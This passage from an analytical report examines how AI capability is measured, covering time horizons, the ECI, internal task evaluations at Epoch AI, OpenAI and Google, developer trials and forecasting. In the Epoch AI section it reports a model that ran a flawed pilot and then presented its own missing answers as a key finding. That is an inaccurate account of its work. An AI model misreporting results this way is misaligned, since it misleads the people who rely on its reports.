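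The difference between software and other work does not fully explain why the MIT slope is shallower than METR's. The MIT slope was nearly as shallow for computer and mathematical jobs as for the whole sample, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 11 of the 22 job families. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its steep slope. Errors in the reported task lengths could flatten the MIT slope, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap.

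How each study defines and grades tasks probably explains more. METR's agents must produce something that passes a test, and one mistake can ruin hours of work. In the MIT study, models wrote answers of up to 700 words from prompts that contained all the necessary information. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would have hurt long tasks most and made the slope steeper. But a worker reading a short answer may not be able to tell whether it could replace several days of work, which would make long tasks look easier than they are.

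The shallow slope also makes time horizons hard to interpret. Between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%. On the MIT curve, this means the models could complete tasks about 43 times as long with the same 60% success rate, a doubling time of 2.7 months. With the slope from METR's data, the same improvement would make the horizon only 2.6 times as long, a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

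### What follows for each kind of test

The evidence favours test suites and combined scores such as the ECI for tracking progress over several years. Models released years apart differ so much in overall strength that most benchmarks will rank them in the same order. The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accepts that one number can't describe capability fully but finds that it predicts scores well. A single number is much less useful for choosing between the leading models, which resemble A, B and C more than D and E. Claude Fable 5.2's poor result with the vending machine illustrates this.

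The general factor doesn't show how quickly a system learns, which is what Chollet argues tests should measure. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor reflects achievement, meaning knowledge and skill the models have already acquired, and that they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Factor analysis uses only final scores, so it can't distinguish a quick learner from a system that had more training.

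The MIT results give some support to the view that ability at paid work is broad, since average success ranged only from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. But the selection of tasks had already removed much of the unevenness. For example, repairers' written tasks were eligible but repairs were not. METR suggests reporting a plain success rate instead of a time horizon for tasks whose length has little effect on success.

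None of these datasets adequately covers physical skill, learning over weeks or months, or social judgment. The MIT prompts leave out repeated interactions with other people, and METR notes that its benchmarks mostly miss the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Good tests of these abilities would also help answer Epoch AI's question. The case for a single general ability would be much stronger if the models that lead today's benchmarks were also the best at calming a frightened patient or learning a new workplace over several months, without special training for either.

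## Whether scores predict performance in real jobs

Most defenders of these measures justify them by pointing to real work. OpenAI's GDPval samples tasks from paid occupations, and METR converts success rates into hours of human work. But an exam score or a combined index is of little use to an employer unless models that score higher also do better when people give them real work.

A benchmark could rank two models correctly and still greatly overstate how much of a job either can do, so these two things need to be checked separately. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google all published evidence from their own workplaces. Much of their work is programming, research and analysis, which is close to what benchmarks test. If scores predict performance poorly there, they are unlikely to predict it better in a hospital or a law firm.

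### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI, which failed all of the tasks he gave it. Hong and colleagues expanded his experiment into a collection of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, in five categories. The model has to find the context it needs and use tools, as an employee would. Graders check its output by hand against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements the output meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

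In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these outputs if a person had submitted them. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. For example, when Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

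Hong repeated the test in November with six models, including two new ones that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the lower standard of matching a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

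An average of 82% is compatible with no acceptable work at all. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is

0.82^20 ≈ 2%.

A model would need a 97% chance of meeting each requirement to produce acceptable work half the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time without taking over a task, then do so quite suddenly. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in one try, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed the task from the test. Its removal is part of the reason no model met the standard on any task.

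The 17-point gap between the two leaders is a clearer problem for the ECI, on which they nearly tie. On a benchmark like WeirdML, where one ECI point is worth about two percentage points, such a gap would require an ECI lead of about eight points. But the index had done well a month earlier, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were only two ECI points apart, according to Lee, and tied on Epoch AI's tasks. With only a few kinds of task from one employer, an unusually good or bad result in a single category could also move a model's average by several points. These results suggest that an ECI tie doesn't guarantee a tie at work, which fits the previous section's evidence on leading models.

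### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has many more real tasks to draw on, because its researchers use coding agents all day. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. The research organisation's agents together ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

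OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for this work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

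In the September post, OpenAI explains that it grades these tasks with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. The company groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures rest on the same method, these exclusions could greatly affect the reported success rates. Suppose the classifier reaches a verdict on only 50 of 100 tasks and counts 23 successes. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if all the excluded tasks failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded.

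The classifier may also count too many successes. An AI grader that the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human graders did. Grading is easier in some of the cases OpenAI's classifier handles, since a program that crashes has plainly failed, but the classifier could easily miss a subtle flaw in an experiment.

The mix of tasks changes from month to month as well. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. In January most of what agents produced was research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Such a shift can raise the average without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers at first delegate only inference coding, where agents succeed 25% of the time,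 and later switch 39% of the tasks to checks on training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time. The overall rate becomes

0.61 × 25% + 0.39 × 79% ≈ 46%,

an increase almost as large as the one OpenAI reported.

The success rate can also fall even as agents improve, because researchers give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust. OpenAI says that higher-level and longer tasks have become more common. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. The rate also excludes tasks that nobody would think of giving to an agent. High-level planning, for instance, is still a tiny share of agents' output. The 46% therefore covers only the work researchers chose to hand over, and the success rate across all of a researcher's two-to-four-hour tasks would probably be lower.

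Human help also makes a large difference. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern includes working under human direction. An agent that needs correcting twice a day may save the person supervising it a lot of time, but it would fail most benchmarks.

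According to Newsroom America, OpenAI concluded that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, provides similar evidence. It finds that people remain involved even where parts of AI research are being automated, and that there has been "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Yet in the same month, the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with Google's own memory features.

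### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. He converted models' ECI scores into the time horizons expected on METR's tasks at 80% success, then compared these with the horizons in the companies' data. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

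His ratios are larger still when he uses the best model available on 1 September, whoever made it. He estimates that model's benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the internal horizons themselves:

26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes (OpenAI)

26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes (Google)

Agents at these companies were 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes, while the benchmark trend suggested tasks of more than three working days. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each model with itself, so they are the fairer test of whether scores predict performance at work. They correspond to benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

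Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can grade as pass or fail, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messiness of real work, even in computer science. He credits METR with trying to fix the problem.

One objection to Naam's comparison is that it relies on estimated horizons. The ECI wasn't designed to predict METR's results, and even METR's direct measurements are very uncertain for strong models. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. If that model's true horizon were at the lower end of its interval, and the benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison were too high by the same factor, the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 15. Naam also compares the internal data with the forecast *AI 2027*, which doesn't depend on the ECI, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. But those ratios only show that the forecast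 was too high, which could be true even if the benchmarks behind it are accurate.

A better check is to compare horizons at 50% success, without using the ECI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their internal 50% horizon must have been a little over two hours. METR's November update put the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week. If that means 40 hours, METR's figure is about 17 times OpenAI's. Both figures are rough, but the gap is still large when calculated without the ECI.

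Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in another team's system, or to get a good result from an idea that doesn't work. No agent or person could succeed at these tasks, but each one counts as a failure. Even a few have a large effect at 80% success, because the agent must be more reliable on everything else to compensate. The table shows how much of the gap would remain for different shares of impossible tasks, if success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's suite.

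| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 33 times |
| 10% | 89% | 14 times |
| 15% | 94% | 6 times |
| 19% | 99% | none |

If about one in five delegated tasks were impossible, that alone could account for the whole gap at 80% success, so the objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 33. But at 50% success, the same share of impossible tasks would only reduce the gap from about 17 times to about 10.

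Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and he also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

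That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It also relies heavily on tasks with clear answers, so it can't show that Anthropic's models do as well at messy work as their scores suggest. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this would keep useful information from other developers. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and says it should publish data like OpenAI's.

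Even if Anthropic is ahead, its lead can't explain why the companies' internal results disagree with the benchmark estimates, because Naam compared the two for the same models. A lead would matter only for his further claim that AI progress as a whole is slower than the forecasts.

A stronger objection is that the two sets of hours may measure different people's time. METR times people who are new to a task, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the company's code, an hour in those estimates represents much more work than an hour in METR's. Correcting for this would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. If some tasks are also impossible, little of the gap might remain.

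Naam's ratios are therefore poor estimates of how much the benchmarks exaggerate ability. His practical warning still holds, because employers think in terms of their own staff's hours. A manager who took a six-hour benchmark horizon to mean that most of a day's work could be delegated without checking would be badly disappointed.

His claim that the gap is widening is less certain. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%. Assuming the slope of GPT-5's curve, this means the horizon grew 3.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every 3.8 months. That is close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest suite. Changes in what researchers delegate could have distorted either trend. Both trends could also be real, with agents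 getting better at longer tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

### Passing the tests and being usable

Grading methods explain part of the gap. Most coding benchmarks only check whether code passes automated tests. A company that has to maintain the code for years also cares whether it is easy for other programmers to understand, follows the project's conventions and includes its own tests.

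METR compared automatic tests with holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is usable. In 2025 it gave 18 tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of it could be used without changes. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few tests and poor formatting. A person could fix many of these in minutes, so the code still had some value.

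In a larger comparison in 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests. METR allowed for the fact that maintainers are sometimes inconsistent and reject good code written by people too. Human contributors normally revise their work after a review, but the agents couldn't, which put them at a disadvantage.

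Rejections on this scale have a large effect on time horizons. If a model passes the automatic tests on 60% of tasks of a certain length, and maintainers accept half of those solutions, its success rate falls to 30%. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that drop is equivalent to a time horizon four to five times shorter. The ranking of models might not change, since a model that writes better code will usually do better under both kinds of grading, but the estimate of how much of a programmer's work a model can do unaided would be lower.

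### Trials of people working with AI

The evidence so far concerns how well AI does a task, but an employer may care more about whether staff get more done with it. METR has tried to measure this with randomised trials, which can separate the effect of AI from other reasons some people work faster.

The first trial used data from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI made the developers about 20% slower, although the developers thought it had made them faster. The best models of the time already did well on coding benchmarks, so their scores failed to predict a benefit at work. The result is now historical, since it describes early-2025 tools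 and developers with unusually deep knowledge of their code, who had the least to gain from help.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded in February 2026 that its data were unreliable. The main problem was that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from it. If AI doubled the speed of half of all developers and didn't help the rest, a trial that everyone in the first half refused to join would find no effect.

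Becker and colleagues also reported that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had probably changed who signed up, and that some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become useful to them, though the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about this.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that avoids the problem of asking people to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

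This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a benchmark score, because people were directing the work and correcting mistakes. But it covers a single task, and the result is a running time that a program can measure, which is the kind of goal that current models handle best. The trial also compares one AI model with another, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. Nor does an eight-hour experiment show what would happen over a whole project. If optimising code takes up a tenth of a researcher's week and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the week's work takes only about 4% less time:

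0.1 × (1 − 1/1.8) ≈ 4%.

The gain grows if AI also speeds up the other nine-tenths. The parts it doesn't speed up come to take most of the time. OpenAI also expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of people's time.

### Tracking adoption and impact instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption and impact matter more than capability scores. They say a better model has no economic effect until somebody builds a useful product with it and organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. On this view, a claim that a model has reached AGI predicts very little about what will happen next, and observers should instead find out who uses AI, for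 which tasks, and what has changed as a result.

They also doubt that exams measure the right skills, since a model can pass the bar exam but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Hong and colleagues note that AI has saturated one benchmark after another while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. Their results suggest one reason, which is that an employer saves some time but can't hand over a task if a person must still check and repair every output.

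OpenAI's September post contains several measurements of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor want. Some teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. Requests in one of the main internal help channels also fell. The most likely explanation is that agents were solving people's problems. No benchmark score could have shown these declines.

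Other measures of adoption are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. The agents may be extremely valuable, or their users may have no reason to economise. Use also depends on price, regulation and habit. Hospitals might be slow to adopt an excellent system because of liability rules, and millions of people might use a mediocre one because it came free with their phones.

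Narayanan and Kapoor are right about jobs and economic growth, because a capability that nobody uses has no effect on either. Their approach is less suitable for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, because a narrow tool like the spreadsheet can have an enormous impact. It also works badly for dangerous abilities, because data on adoption would come only after attacks had happened. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities because of what the model could do in tests.

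## What a point, a dollar or an hour of progress means

Data on adoption can show that people use AI more each year, but many claims go further and say how fast the technology is improving or how far it still has to go. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, a 30-point rise in about 29 months. If every point took the same amount of progress, GPT-5 would be more than halfway to general intelligence, and the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months at that rate, until early 2029. But the missing points include all ten for long-term memory storage, and nobody knows whether those are as easy to gain as ten points for mathematics.

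Claims about speed have the same problem, because "twice as fast" only has a clear meaning if equal distances on the scale stand for equal gains. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that this compares progress on the ECI since October 2025 with progress over the preceding year and a half. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) One of Anthropic's safety rules depends on a similar comparison. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed if overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

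### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. The winner beat the runner-up, but the gap could have been a second or an hour. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the freezing point of water. Length is a ratio scale, where zero means no length, so four metres is twice as long as two.

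An ordinal scale is enough to say which model is better. A claim that progress has sped up needs an interval scale, and a claim that one model is twice as capable as another also needs a true zero.

Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is even an interval scale (Lewis (2026), in *General capability*). A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to match what people care about. Scores can still be good enough for ranking when these links are loose. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would say they are 50% better. Sprinting is an exception. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, because the time and the ability are almost the same thing.

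### Percentage points

A model that scores zero on a test may still have some of the ability being tested, and a perfect score rarely means complete mastery. Slower gains near 100% may therefore be due to the test's ceiling. A point can also matter more on some parts of the scale than on others. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, while an AI that made scientific breakthroughs in even a few percent of its attempts could be transformative.

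The ECI avoids the ceiling, but the distances it gives between models depend on the S-shaped curve it uses to convert scores into ability. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. With the ECI's curve and a slope of 1, their abilities are 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. With a straight line, the gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress is slowing. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's researchers tried both kinds of conversion and found that the two fitted the data about equally well.

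This choice mostly affects small differences, and Lewis accepts that the broad picture would look similar either way. A bigger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Progress on the ECI appears to speed up in mid-2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models and benchmark designers released many new tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. By Lewis's rough calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from giving reasoning models more reasoning tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer models may have improved faster.

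### Dollars

A dollar is worth the same whichever model earns it, and zero dollars means no money, so it makes sense to say that one model earned three times as much as another. But earnings measure what work is worth to buyers, which need not be proportional to ability. The best footballers can earn many times as much as an average professional because winners take most of the rewards, even though Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as one. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra made nearly three times as much money from its vending machine as Claude Fable 5.1, but that doesn't make it three times as good a manager.

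Lewis still thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress. For questions about the economy, money is close to what people care about, and everyone would understand why a doubling of unemployment matters.

### Hours

METR's time horizon also has a true zero, and a four-hour task takes a person twice as long as a two-hour one. Lewis objects that treating these hours as amounts of capability leads to absurd conclusions. METR estimates a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, so by this measure it was a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The same thing happens with any quantity that more than doubles in one step.

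Lewis suggests that the time horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how hard they find it. Someone might recall a times table in a second but need weeks with a textbook to answer a graduate exam question. If Lewis is right, each doubling of the horizon represents about the same gain in ability, and exponential growth in hours is compatible with steady progress.

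The best argument for measuring progress in hours is that hours mean something outside the test. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to say by how much. Hours avoid that problem, and employers often pay by the hour. For someone who wants to know how much work AI could take over, "it can do tasks twice as long" may describe progress better than "it gained one more unit of ability".

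Lewis takes this reply seriously but finds only a loose link between time horizons and usefulness. As the best horizon rose from about one hour to about five, the effect METR measured on developers' speed went from about 20% slower to about 20% faster. METR considers the later figure unreliable. An hour on one suite may also differ from an hour on another. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite and 38 on WeirdML. One difference is in the human baselines. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use AI on its machine learning research problems, while the WeirdML estimates assume a researcher without AI.

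Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty within METR's suite. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models, then compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Over most of the range, difficulty rises by a similar amount with each doubling, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

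They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's graph is therefore a good measure of some ability to do these tasks, even if the numbers on its axis are not exactly hours.

### Why the same progress has different curves

METR's data can be plotted as a fairly straight line or a steep curve, depending on the unit. Lewis plots the share of METR's tasks that the best models complete and gets a roughly straight line until 2024, then a steeper one. Each extra six percentage points on those tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a graph of the time horizon in hours curves sharply upwards.

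Different benchmarks also show different amounts of progress over the same period. OpenAI's researchers described progress on GDPval as roughly linear. The score rose from 39% for GPT-5 to 71% for GPT-5.2, but on the Remote Labor Index the same two models went from 1.7% to 2.5%. The best automation rate on that index then reached 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% in November, partly because the test setup had improved.

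A simple example shows how steady improvement could produce all three patterns. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Wins against a professional | Time horizon | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1 hour | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 2 hours | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 4 hours | 8% |
| 3 | 62% | 8 hours | 38% |
| 4 | 73% | 16 hours | 70% |

The win rate follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − 2)/2)), where C is the model's ability. The curve is almost straight near 50%. The time horizon doubles with each unit of ability, as assumed in METR's scale. A project counts as complete only if the model meets all 20 of its requirements, each with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−C)). That probability rises from 73% in year 1 to 95% in year 3, which raises the completion rate from 0.2% to 38%.

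Someone who saw only the last column might think that AI had suddenly improved in year 3. One unit a year is also a convention. Labelling the abilities 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep the models in the same order and, with a suitably adjusted formula, predict the same results, but ability would appear to grow exponentially.

### METR's modelling assumptions

Even in a single unit, the curve depends on how researchers analyse the data. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry looked at how much these choices affect the time horizon. He begins with an error that METR had just corrected in its fitting program, a regularisation penalty that made each model's success curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less.

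Better performance can also lower a model's fitted time horizon. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task of under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model occasionally failed easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and extended it further into long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

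Noise in the task lengths has a less certain effect. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable human time, 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so the strongest models get credit for harder work than they did. Correcting for this might reduce their 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

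Some of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's horizon by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from five machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five. Barry therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

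These problems matter for claims about the speed of progress because they affect the newest models most. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon 2.5 times as long, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 7 hours 11 minutes and Opus 4.5's is unchanged, the increase is only 1.5-fold and the doubling time is 4.5 months.

### From 40 hours to 200

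Uncertainty about the doubling time greatly affects forecasts. If the best models now have a horizon of 40 hours (about one working week), reaching 200 hours (five working weeks) will take log₂(5) ≈ 2.32 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 200 hours |
|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 3.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 4.9 months | 11.4 months |

The middle row uses the doubling time reported for METR's newest suite. An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the starting horizon is really 28 hours, 30% lower than assumed, the forecast at a doubling time of 3.6 months moves from 8.4 to 10.2 months.

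All three rows also assume that the doubling time stays the same. If tasks of 40 to 200 hours turn out to be unusually easy or hard for AI compared with the time they take people, the forecast will be wrong even if models improve at a steady rate.

### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

An exponential curve never reaches infinity. If a general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, as Thomas Kwa of METR thinks it arguably would, then the doubling time has to shrink as models approach generality. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for infinitely many doublings is

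3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months.

If the time horizon followed a curve that became infinite in three years, it would take about 7.8 months to grow from 40 hours to 200, compared with 8.4 months on an ordinary exponential. The measurements are so uncertain that the two curves would be almost impossible to tell apart in the coming year.

Cotra suggests that the doubling time might shrink because longer tasks are often easier to divide. Each step of a one-hour debugging task depends on the last, but a month-long software project splits more easily into parts for different people, and a project that takes years of work nearly always does. Very few tasks may therefore require a long stretch of work that can't be divided. An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts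 this would fully work, because workers do better when they understand the whole project. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses horizons measured against people, who also fail more often at longer tasks. Such a horizon is the task length at which an AI loses its lead over people. Suppose the AI leads by 2 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success) on one-minute tasks, and each time the task length doubles, its log-odds fall by 0.6 and people's by 0.4. The lead disappears after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If the AI's log-odds fall by only 0.5 per doubling, the lead disappears after 20 doublings, at about two years. If they fall by 0.4, it never disappears, and the horizon is infinite. A horizon could therefore become infinite without an infinitely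 capable model. But a small error in the slope can change the estimate from hours to years, and the post describes the trend in the slopes as quite noisy.

AI could also speed up its own development. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Surpassing them means that a company would rather keep the AI than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

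Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what happens after AI automates its own research. Better models provide more research labour, but that labour has to produce more research progress, and the progress has to produce better models. The recent doubling in speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop this almost immediately. But a shortage could still slow the process later, and some improvements may only be possible with larger training runs. Davidson now considers a runaway acceleration only moderately more likely than before. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

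The data so far can be explained without faster-than-exponential growth. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a definite date. That comparison leaves out the faster growth since then, but Lewis offers another explanation for the speed-up that began in 2024. It began around when the best models had finished METR's very short tasks and moved on to longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on.

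The argument about splitting projects similarly implies that if tasks above 80 hours are hardly more difficult for AI than 80-hour ones, the time horizon could rise sharply while the underlying ability improves at the same rate as before. That rise would have large practical consequences, but it wouldn't show that AI research had sped up.

### A forecast made in January

Forecasts in hours can at least be checked. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster. Cotra also gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. In March, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

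If the working week in METR's November update means 40 hours, the result is at the upper end of the January range and well short of the March guess, with a few weeks of the year left. The horizon would have grown from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, doubling about every four months. That is faster than the trend before 2024 but slower than the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggested, although METR used different suites for the two estimates.

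## What happens to each measure when developers train towards it

Forecasts like Cotra's rely on a score meaning the same thing next year as it does today. That becomes less certain once developers make a benchmark their goal, because they can train for it directly. A useful measure of progress has to keep its meaning when developers do this, and it has to cost no more than somebody is willing to pay.

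A benchmark loses its meaning when scores rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Saturation alone doesn't make it meaningless. If models reach 100% on a translation test because they have learned to translate, the test has measured what it was meant to measure.

### Goodhart's law

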